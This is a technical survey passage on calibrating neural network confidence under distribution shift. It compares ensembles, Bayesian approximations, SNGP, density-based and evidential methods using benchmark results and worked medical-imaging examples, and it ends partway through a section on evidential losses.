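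Even for methods that use no outliers, results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the inputs are. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether confidence separated STL-10 test images from unrelated inputs. Mixup raised the AUC from 73% to 96% for random noise, but only from 81% to 83% for photographs of classes outside the training set.

A model can succeed on unrelated inputs and still fail on shifted data because the correct confidence is different. A model that chooses between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" should report 50% confidence on a knee X-ray. On chest X-rays from a new hospital, where it is right 80% of the time, it should report 80% on average. The table shows three such models, all with 80% accuracy at the new hospital.

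| Outliers used in training | Confidence on knee X-rays | Confidence at the new hospital | Calibration gap at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 15 points too high |
| X-rays of other body parts | 50% | 95% | 15 points too high |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | 50% | 50% | 30 points too low |

The second model solves the knee problem completely but does not change the calibration gap. The third would score very well on a test that rewards flagging anything from a new source, but its confidence does not help a doctor decide which new scans to trust.

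Good calibration does not guarantee good detection of unrelated inputs. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet gave an ECE of 5.5% and an AUC of 85.0% for separating test images from CIFAR-10 images. Four calibration methods, including that of Ni and colleagues, reduced ECE to 1.4–2.1% but also lowered AUC to 80.9–83.3%.

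## Averaging over several models

Unlike altering the training inputs, averaging the predictions of several networks does not require a guess about how the data will change. Networks that fit the same training data can respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, and where they disagree, their average prediction is less confident than their individual predictions typically are. Averaging requires more computation during training, at every prediction, or both.

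### Why disagreement lowers confidence

Suppose a hospital trains three networks on the same scans, each from different random starting weights. The table gives the tumour probability that each network assigns to each of three new scans.

| Scan | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training hospital | 96% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| From an unfamiliar scanner | 95% | 90% | 25% | 70% |
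| With a marker that all three networks rely on | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

After training, the networks agree on the first scan, but the training scans did little to determine their answers on the second. Two networks classify the second scan as unhealthy, with 95% and 90% confidence, and the third classifies it as healthy with 75% confidence. Averaging their probabilities gives 70% confidence that the scan is unhealthy. Averaging doesn't reduce overconfidence on the third scan, because the networks all learned the same shortcut and are all overconfident.

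Averaging several models' predicted probabilities either lowers confidence or leaves it equal to the models' average confidence, because no model gives the class with the highest averaged probability more than its own top probability. This happens whether or not the models were overconfident. If they are already calibrated and the averaged prediction is at least as accurate as they are, the averaged prediction is usually underconfident.

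Averaging also improves proper scoring rules. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, relate the gain in Brier score directly to disagreement. For $M$ networks with predictions $p_m$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{BS}(p_m) - \mathrm{BS}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_m(p_{mk})$$

If the second scan shows a tumour, the three networks have Brier scores of 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.5625, which average 0.192, while the averaged prediction scores 0.09. If the patient is healthy, the networks' scores average 0.592 and the averaged prediction scores 0.49. Averaging the predictions therefore lowers the error by 0.102 in both cases. The averaged prediction scores better than the networks do on average, but not necessarily better than the best one. Network A alone would have scored far better if there was a tumour,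 though nobody could have known that in advance.

Disagreement between networks also helps distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which a single softmax output cannot do. If three networks had each given the second scan 70%, the average would be the same, but the matching outputs would suggest that the scan itself is ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty, whereas a split between 95% and 25% suggests epistemic uncertainty.

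### Where the models come from

Bayesian statistics offers a general recipe for choosing the models. Let $w$ be a network's weights and $D$ the training data. A prior $p(w)$ states which weights are plausible before training, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which favours plausible weights that fit the data. The prediction averages over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

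Ordinary training with weight decay estimates only the most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it with samples $w_m$ and differ in how they obtain them.

A **deep ensemble**, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a set of networks trained separately, each on all the data. Their training differs only in the random starting weights and the order of the batches. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the original experiments used 5 to 15 members. Five members clearly outperformed a single network, and using more than ten added little.

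**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during prediction and runs the same image through the network many times, so each run uses a slightly different sub-network.

**Variational inference** replaces each weight with a bell curve, or Gaussian, whose mean and variance the network learns. Training maximises

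$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution. The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. The common "mean-field" version treats all weights as independent.

The **Laplace approximation** measures how sharply the log posterior curves around a trained network's weights. It then centers a Gaussian on those weights, making it wider in directions where changing them has less effect on how well the network fits the data. Developers often apply the method to only the last layer, which takes a single pass through the training data.

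**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves snapshots of the weights, often about 30, late in training as the optimiser moves around a good solution. It then fits a Gaussian to the snapshots and draws new networks from it.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, measured the training times in the table relative to one ordinary network.

| Method | What it samples | Training time | Cost of a prediction with $M$ samples |
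|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Separately trained networks | $M$ times | $M$ full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Sub-networks of one network | 1.0 | $M$ full passes |
| Variational inference, all layers | Weights from a learned Gaussian | 5 to 6 times | $M$ full passes |
| Laplace, last layer | Last-layer weights around a trained solution | 1.0 | One full pass and $M$ through the last layer |
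| SWAG | Weights near the end of one training run | 1.0 to 1.5 | $M$ full passes |

A deep ensemble also stores $M$ networks, while mean-field variational inference stores two numbers per weight. In return, the ensemble's members can reach quite different solutions, whereas the other four methods, in their usual form, explore the region around a single solution. A developer can also combine the methods, for instance by training five networks, fitting SWAG to each and averaging the predictions of models sampled from all five.

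### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared ordinary training and temperature scaling with ensembles of ten networks, dropout, stochastic variational inference (SVI), and versions of dropout and SVI that sample only the last layer. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in per cent over the 80 corruption settings, including the lower and upper quartiles.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
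|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| SVI | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Deep ensembles had no advantage over dropout in the easier settings, but in the harder ones they were clearly better and also the most accurate. Temperature scaling helped more in the easier settings, removing about 60% of the error at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10 but less than 40% at the upper quartile. Its single temperature is fitted on clean validation images and stays the same however badly the test images are damaged, whereas disagreement between networks can grow with the damage. Developers can combine the two methods by fitting a temperature to each member of the ensemble or to the average.

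Ensembles kept improving as they grew to 50 networks, but five gave most of the gain. Sampling only the last layer takes less computation than training an ensemble, but on CIFAR-10 both last-layer methods had a median ECE of about 13.5%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

The ranking was different on some other data. SVI did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, even though it was the least accurate method on clean ones. It was hard to train on other data, and Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet. They also trained networks to predict clicks on online advertisements, then simulated shift by replacing random categories in the data. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout did better once the replacement rate exceeded 60%. The ensembles' median ECE was 10.0%, no better than the 9.7% from ordinary training. Temperature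 scaling worsened both ECE and the Brier score.

In one test, networks trained on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria had to classify a mix of those classes and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Natural shifts and pre-trained networks

The 2019 image results come from corrupted photographs and networks trained from scratch. Seligmann and colleagues instead used six WILDS tasks, and in five of them they fine-tuned pre-trained networks. They also replaced ECE with a signed version:

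$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

Without the absolute value, the binning has no effect, and the result is overall accuracy minus average confidence. Negative values mean overconfidence. Overconfident and underconfident predictions could cancel, but nearly all of a given model's calibration errors were in the same direction, so the signed and unsigned values were usually almost the same size.

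The table covers iWildCam's wildlife photographs, FMoW's satellite images and RxRx1's cell images. In RxRx1, the model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, using images from new laboratory batches. Each entry gives accuracy in per cent, with sECE in percentage points in brackets.

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 (−14.0) | 51.8 (−35.3) | 8.3 (−26.2) |
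| Dropout | 71.0 (−13.8) | 51.5 (−34.9) | 8.3 (−28.8) |
| SWAG | 73.3 (−11.7) | 52.0 (−32.7) | 8.6 (−30.1) |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2 (−1.5) | 56.9 (−12.8) | 12.2 (−6.1) |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 76.3 (−0.8) | 57.1 (−12.2) | 12.1 (−7.3) |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 76.2 (−3.3) | 57.0 (−12.4) | 12.6 (−7.8) |

Ensembling helped far more than sampling around a single solution. On iWildCam, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered average confidence from 84.8% to 76.7%, closing nearly all of the gap between the two. Adding dropout or SWAG to the ensemble took little extra training time, but it raised accuracy by at most another point and did not consistently improve calibration.

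The Laplace approximation gave inconsistent results across datasets. It reduced the calibration error to about 5 points on iWildCam, but on FMoW it cut accuracy to 37%, and drawing ten times as many samples did not help.

Large calibration errors remained even with ensembles. In the FMoW region where accuracy was lowest, the deep ensemble was right 34% of the time, but its average confidence was 61%. On PovertyMap, where a network estimates the wealth of African villages and towns from satellite images, the researchers compared the stated probability of prediction intervals with how often the intervals contained the true value. The average discrepancy was 38 points for ordinary training and 28 for a deep ensemble. A variational method that learns several Gaussian components had the smallest discrepancy, at 21 points.

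Ensembles can also be underconfident, because ensembling only lowers confidence. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a single SWAG network had an ECE of 1.8%. An ensemble of SWAG networks was 3 points more accurate, but its underconfidence raised the ECE to 8.2%.

### Why ensembles did not help the language models

The two text tasks gave very different results. In CivilComments, models predict whether an online comment is toxic and are scored on the demographic group for which they do worst. In Amazon, they predict the star rating of a product review by someone whose reviews weren't in the training data. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, for both tasks.

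| Method | CivilComments, worst group: accuracy | sECE | CivilComments, all: sECE | Amazon: accuracy | sECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.0 | −35.3 | −1.2 | 65.5 | −6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9 | −34.9 | −1.0 | 65.9 | −5.8 |
| SWAG | 44.8 | −18.4 | +15.2 | 63.9 | +3.1 |
| Variational, last layer | 53.7 | −36.1 | −5.6 | 69.5 | −15.4 |

Averaging four or five networks worked hardly better than using one. On the worst CivilComments group, the ensemble was wrong more than half the time, yet its average confidence was 77%. Its members evidently made the same mistakes with similar confidence, like the three networks that relied on the marker.

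Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members start close together, from the same pre-trained weights, and end up at the same solution. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their image networks also started from shared pre-trained weights, yet gained a great deal from ensembling. They rule out short training, since a CivilComments run made 84,000 weight updates and an iWildCam run made 97,000. But the learning rate was three to ten times smaller for text than for the three image tasks in the earlier table, which may have kept the members closer to their common start. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may also be specific to that model.

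Neither alternative solved the problem. Last-layer variational inference raised accuracy on the worst group by 12 points but remained just as overconfident there, and its NLL rose from 1.46 to 2.19. SWAG halved the worst group's overconfidence by lowering confidence everywhere, which made it underconfident overall, with 88% accuracy and 73% average confidence across all comments. A constant penalty on confidence also reduces the worst group's overconfidence but makes the model underconfident overall.

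### Batch normalisation and the drop on Camelyon17

Seligmann and colleagues left Camelyon17 out of their main comparison because they traced much of the drop in performance on it to the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide by a standard deviation. Both numbers come from the current batch of images during training, but normally come from running averages over the training data when the network is in use.

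Those averages can be wrong at a new hospital. Suppose a signal had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a different stain moves the mean to 16. After normalisation, the signal centres on 3 instead of 0, and later layers receive values that were rare in training.

When Seligmann and colleagues normalised the test images with statistics from the test batches, the accuracy gap between the hospitals and the large variation between training runs both disappeared. Much of the 23-point drop that Koh and colleagues reported on Camelyon17 may therefore come from normalising with statistics from the training data, and a method that looks robust on this dataset may just depend less on those statistics. The fix requires a batch of images from the new hospital. It may also work less well in a screening clinic, where a batch with very few tumours would have different statistics.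 In Camelyon17, half of the patches show tumours in both the training and test data.

### When more exact Bayesian averaging does worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that approximating the posterior more closely can give worse results under shift. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a simulation that draws weights from the posterior itself but is far too slow for everyday use. Even their small networks took several hours on eight graphics processors. In the result they set out to explain, a 20-layer network averaged with HMC was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than one with ordinary MAP training on clean CIFAR-10 images. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

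"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" traces the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is stored as zero. The weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero, so no value fits the training data better than another, and their posterior is the same as their prior. HMC therefore draws their values at random from the prior. MAP training sets them to zero, because weight decay penalises any other value.

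Noise in the corners then affects the two methods differently. Suppose 100 corner pixels change from 0 to 1, and each of their weights is random with a standard deviation of 0.1. Together, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to a hidden unit's input. Averaging over many networks does not cancel this noise, because the ReLU cuts off negative values. If the unit's input was otherwise zero, its average output is 0.40 instead of 0. In a model that is linear in its weights, the errors would cancel, and the average prediction would match the MAP prediction.

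Black pixels are only the simplest case. Suppose every training input satisfies some linear relation $c \cdot x = c_0$. For example, grey images stored in colour always have equal red and green values. Adding $tc$ to a unit's weights and subtracting $tc_0$ from its bias changes the unit's input by

$$t\,(c \cdot x - c_0)$$

This term is zero on all the training data, so the data cannot determine $t$. On a new image with a colour cast, the term is no longer zero, and each sampled network multiplies it by a different random number. Convolutional networks have the same weakness if the relation holds within every small patch their filters cover. This explanation fits the results, because Bayesian networks did worst on noise, which breaks such relations, and were most competitive on shifted or rotated digits.

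The methods that need less compute largely avoid the problem because they approximate the posterior less closely. A deep ensemble averages MAP solutions, SWAG's late snapshots have small weights in these directions, and dropout samples parts of a MAP network. Mean-field variational inference is affected more than these methods but less than HMC. On noisy MNIST digits, a fully connected network was 71% accurate with MAP training, 63% with mean-field variational inference and 43% with HMC.

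Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior, EmpCov, that allows little randomness where the training data do not vary. The first-layer weights come from

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $c \cdot x$ never varies, the variance of the weights along $c$ is just $\epsilon$. For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58%. It did not help much with fog or added brightness, which shift the average value of the pixels. A second prior handles these by keeping the weights in each filter close to a sum of zero, so that uniform brightening has little effect. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, EmpCov still left the Bayesian network behind MAP training.

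Setting the undetermined weights to zero means assuming that anything new in the input is irrelevant. That is right for noise in the corner of an image but may be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of shadow on a scan, where disagreement between sampled networks would be a useful warning.

These experiments measured accuracy, and the calibration results are not as bad. Seligmann and colleagues compared saved HMC predictions with other methods on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

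| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MAP) training | 68.9% | 21.7% | 1.49 |
| HMC | 59.2% | 5.5% | 1.23 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.3% | 7.5% | 0.94 |

HMC was 10 points less accurate than MAP training, but it was much better calibrated and had lower NLL. It also trailed by 2 points on clean images, so corruption explains only part of the lost accuracy. Other researchers have doubted that these HMC samples represent the posterior well, because separate runs disagree. A deep ensemble easily beat HMC on accuracy and NLL. The method whose predictions were closest to HMC's, an ensemble built with a newer variational technique called iVON, was 8 points less accurate than the deep ensemble, so closeness to HMC did not guarantee good results.

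### Several small networks or one large one

Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its members but argue that a single larger network can do as well. They first tested whether disagreement is what makes ensembles more cautious under shift. If the uncertainty of a prediction is $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, then

$$U(\bar p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{mk}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)$$

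The first term is the disagreement among the members, and the second is their average uncertainty. For the scan from the unfamiliar scanner, disagreement among the three networks contributes 0.20 of the total 0.42, and their average uncertainty contributes 0.22.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members seems to add little information about shift beyond what the members' own probabilities provide. Abe and colleagues checked ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, and found that disagreement was higher on shifted images overall. When they compared shifted and familiar images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Shifted images produced more disagreement because each network's uncertainty about them was already higher. Disagreement still lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction.

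They then compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network had nearly the same Brier score, and both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. More generally, they report that an ensemble's accuracy, Brier score, NLL and calibration error on shifted data are about what one would predict for a single network with the same in-distribution performance.

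Ovadia and colleagues had tested the same possibility and got a different result. Doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network made it no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. They concluded that the ensemble's advantage was not simply due to its size.

The two findings are compatible. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, whereas an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. More importantly, Abe and colleagues claim only that a larger network can match an ensemble if it is chosen to equal the ensemble on in-distribution data. The control experiment shows that extra width does not automatically help, but a better-chosen network might still match the ensemble.

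The choice between an ensemble and a larger network then depends on which is easier for a developer to obtain. Five copies of a working network require no new design and can train in parallel. A larger network needs only one pass per prediction, but the developer has to find a design that improves accuracy without adding the overconfidence that extra capacity has sometimes brought. Seligmann and colleagues compared their ensembles with single networks the size of one member, so it is unclear whether one bigger network would have matched their large gains on iWildCam and FMoW.

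## Networks that represent unfamiliarity directly

An ensemble requires several networks, and it detects an unfamiliar input only if they disagree about it. Researchers have also tried to build a measure of unfamiliarity into a single network. One approach lowers the network's confidence as an input gets further from the training data. Another trains the network to predict a distribution over possible sets of probabilities instead of a single set, so that a wide distribution can indicate a lack of knowledge.

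### How a network loses track of distance

The hidden layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes the logits from them. Training favours only features that separate the classes, so the network can discard other information about the image. Very different images can then end up with nearly the same features, which researchers call feature collapse. For example, if a tumour detector learns to respond only to bright round spots, a tumour and a metal button on the patient's gown will have nearly the same features, and no last layer can treat them differently.

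Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, trained an ordinary network on two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. Points that lay far from both crescents ended up close to the training points in the network's feature space, and the network classified them with high confidence.

Keeping the features apart is not enough, because the confidence of an ordinary last layer depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes. An input far from all training data can also be far from that boundary, which is why ReLU networks assign near-certain probabilities to extreme inputs.

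Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give a theoretical reason for tracking distance. They assume that the correct answers outside the training domain could be anything, and look for the prediction with the best worst-case score. For the Brier score and the log-likelihood, it is

$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\;p(y \mid x, \text{familiar}) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\,\frac{1}{K}$$

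If a two-class model gives a scan a 95% chance of showing a tumour, and the scan has a 60% chance of coming from the familiar domain, the best prediction under the worst-case assumption is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 77%. This assumption is cautious. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a pickup truck is unfamiliar to a network that has only seen other trucks, but "truck" is still a sensible guess. Similarly, the model's prediction is still a sensible guess for most scans from a new hospital.

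### SNGP step by step

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes both the hidden layers and the last layer.

**Spectral normalisation** keeps different inputs apart in the hidden layers. It relies on residual blocks, which many modern networks use. Such a block adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha < 1$ times the change in the input, it can't cancel the difference between two inputs. After $L$ blocks,

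$$(1-\alpha)^{L}\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{L}\,\|x - x'\|$$

The method limits $\alpha$ by limiting each weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, it estimates the norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. If the estimate exceeds a limit $c$, the method scales the matrix down to bring the norm to $c$. With $c = 0.9$, for example, it multiplies a matrix whose norm is 3 by 0.3.

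The guarantee is loose. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, two inputs at distance 1 can end up anywhere between 0.001 and 58 apart, so near-collapse is still possible. The guarantee also fails if $\alpha$ reaches 1. Developers have to tune $c$ because other parts of the network, such as batch normalisation, also rescale the corrections.

**The Gaussian-process output layer** makes the logits depend on distance in feature space. A Gaussian process treats a logit as an unknown function whose values at two inputs have the correlation

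$$k(h, h') = e^{-\|h - h'\|^2/2}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are their features. Before training, every logit has mean 0 and variance 1, and each training example reduces the variance mostly near itself. If we knew a logit exactly at one training point, its variance would be 0 there, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Far from all the data, the mean returns to 0 and the variance to 1, so every class gets the same probability.

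An exact Gaussian process has to compare every pair of training examples, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates it in four steps.

1. It passes the features through a layer of $D = 1024$ cosines, $\Phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh(x) + b)$, whose weights $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. The product $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x')$ approximates the correlation $k$.
2. It computes each logit as $z_k = \Phi(x)^\top\beta_k$ and trains $\beta_k$ together with the hidden layers, using cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. Because cosines stay between −1 and 1, the logits cannot grow without limit as an input moves away.
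3. In the last pass through the training data, it applies a Laplace approximation to the output weights, which gives their covariance $\Sigma_k$:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$$

4. For a new input, it computes the variance $\Phi(x)^\top\Sigma_k\Phi(x)$ of each logit, draws logits with that mean and variance, and averages their softmax probabilities.

Only the last step involves sampling, so each image needs just one pass through the hidden layers. The variance alone lowers confidence only modestly. For example, if the average logits are 2.94 and 0 and each has a variance of 1, confidence falls from 95% to about 90%. A larger drop requires the average logits to move closer together.

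**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification) stores a centre for each class in feature space and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest one. It discourages feature collapse by penalising the network if its output changes too much or too little when the input changes. **Density-based methods** keep an ordinary classifier and estimate how common an input's features were in training. One of them, DDU, applies spectral normalisation during training, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and reports high uncertainty where the density is low. Another, MIR, prevents collapse by also training the network to reconstruct the image from its features.

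### Unrelated inputs and shifted data

Liu and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer network. The last three columns show how well the uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers, how well it separated them from CIFAR-100 images (1 is perfect for both), and the time per image in milliseconds.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Time |
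|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.3% | 15.3% | 72.9% | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 2.5% | 17.8% | 72.5% | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 2.9% | 17.5% | 71.7% | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 1.8% | 9.0% | 74.6% | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| DUQ | 3.4% | 18.3% | 71.6% | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 1.0% | 8.7% | 77.9% | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

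SNGP nearly matched the ensemble's calibration on corrupted images in a sixth of the time, but the ensemble was more accurate and had a lower negative log-likelihood (0.82 vs. 0.94). When both were trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP had a lower expected calibration error on corrupted images than the ensemble (11.7% vs. 13.8%), but its negative log-likelihood was again higher.

Several methods detected house numbers well but were poorly calibrated on corrupted images. DUQ's detection was almost perfect, but it had the highest ECE under corruption. Spectral normalisation and the Gaussian-process layer each improved detection but slightly worsened calibration under corruption when used alone, and only their combination improved both.

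SNGP also worked on text. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, then mixed in requests that the assistant could not serve. With SNGP, the chance that the model was more uncertain about an unserviceable request than a valid one rose from 90% to 97%.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) compared more of these methods on shifted data. Most of the methods produce an uncertainty score that is not a probability, so the researchers could not compute ECE. Instead, they measured the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a random right one, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. The driving column comes from a simulator in which the networks learned to label every pixel of street scenes at midday and were then tested on scenes towards dusk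 and in rain.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than an ordinary network's softmax in every test, and worse than chance in the driving test. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat the softmax, but the two performed equally well in the driving test. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 and on the driving scenes. They attribute this to noisy class centres, though Liu and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100, reaching 78.5% accuracy.

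The density methods fail here because they do not take the prediction into account. A scan from a new machine may have low density because its features are unusual, even though the tumour is obvious and the model classifies it correctly. Another scan may look typical, and so have high density, but lie on the boundary between "tumour" and "healthy". SNGP avoids the problem because it derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities.

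These methods may also measure the wrong distance. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually preserve meaningful distances, because the upper bound limits the effect of pixel noise and the lower bound prevents the network from ignoring real changes. Postels and colleagues suspect the opposite, because spectral normalisation ties the features to ordinary distance between pixel values. For example, darkening every pixel in a 100 × 100 scan by 5 levels moves the image a distance of 500, whereas adding a 5 × 5 lesion that is 50 levels brighter than its surroundings moves it only 250. In Postels and colleagues' tests on rotated digits, a stronger constraint on distances did not reliably give better uncertainty, whereas stronger reconstruction training in MIR did. These results favour their view, though they come from small networks on a simple task.

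### Evidence for each class

Evidential networks drop the softmax. For each class $k$, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$, which works like a count of supporting examples. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities $\pi$:

$$p(\pi \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \text{mean of } \pi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

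The total $S$ is the Dirichlet strength. The larger it is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around its mean. A common measure of uncertainty is $u = K/S$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so a network choosing between three diagnoses has $u = 3/S$.

| Evidence | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation of each | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 33% each | 24 points | 100% |
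| (1, 1, 1) | 33% each | 18 points | 50% |
| (50, 50, 50) | 33% each | 4 points | 2% |

A softmax network would give the same output in all three cases. Evidence of (1, 1, 1) is supposed to mean that the training data contained few patients like this one (epistemic uncertainty). Evidence of (50, 50, 50) would mean that the data contained many similar patients, with the three diagnoses equally common among them (aleatoric uncertainty).

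Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, describe a common version of the training loss. For an example whose correct class is $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln S - \ln \alpha_y + \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy of the mean prediction. The last is a regulariser that penalises evidence for wrong classes. It replaces the correct class's parameter with 1, which gives $\tilde\alpha$, and measures the divergence of the resulting Dirichlet from a flat one. If the first diagnosis is correct, $\alpha = (10, 1, 1)$ gives $\tilde\alpha = (1, 1, 1)$ and no penalty, while $\alpha = (10, 5, 1)$ gives $\tilde\alpha = (1, 5, 1)$ and a divergence of 1.24. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises to 1 over the first passes through the data.

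Prior networks also output a Dirichlet distribution, but they learn it from explicit targets. The target is narrow and centered on the correct class for ordinary training examples, and flat for a separate set of unrelated inputs. As with outlier exposure, the result depends on which unrelated inputs the developer chooses. A later method, EDL-GEN, generates these inputs by distorting a compressed representation of the training examples. The developer also chooses how narrow the target is for ordinary examples, so that spread is assumed rather than estimated from the data.

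### Whether the spread measures a lack of knowledge

To measure epistemic uncertainty, the spread of the Dirichlet must shrink as the training set grows. Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that minimising a common type of evidential loss does not make it shrink this way. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extend the argument to more kinds of loss and to regression and count data.

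Some methods draw probabilities from the predicted distribution, compute the loss of each draw, and average the losses. Take scans of a kind that show a tumour 80% of the time, and compare Dirichlets that all have the correct mean:

| Parameters (tumour, healthy) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0.555 |
| (80, 20) | 0.505 |
| (800, 200) | 0.501 |
| All mass at 80% | 0.500 |

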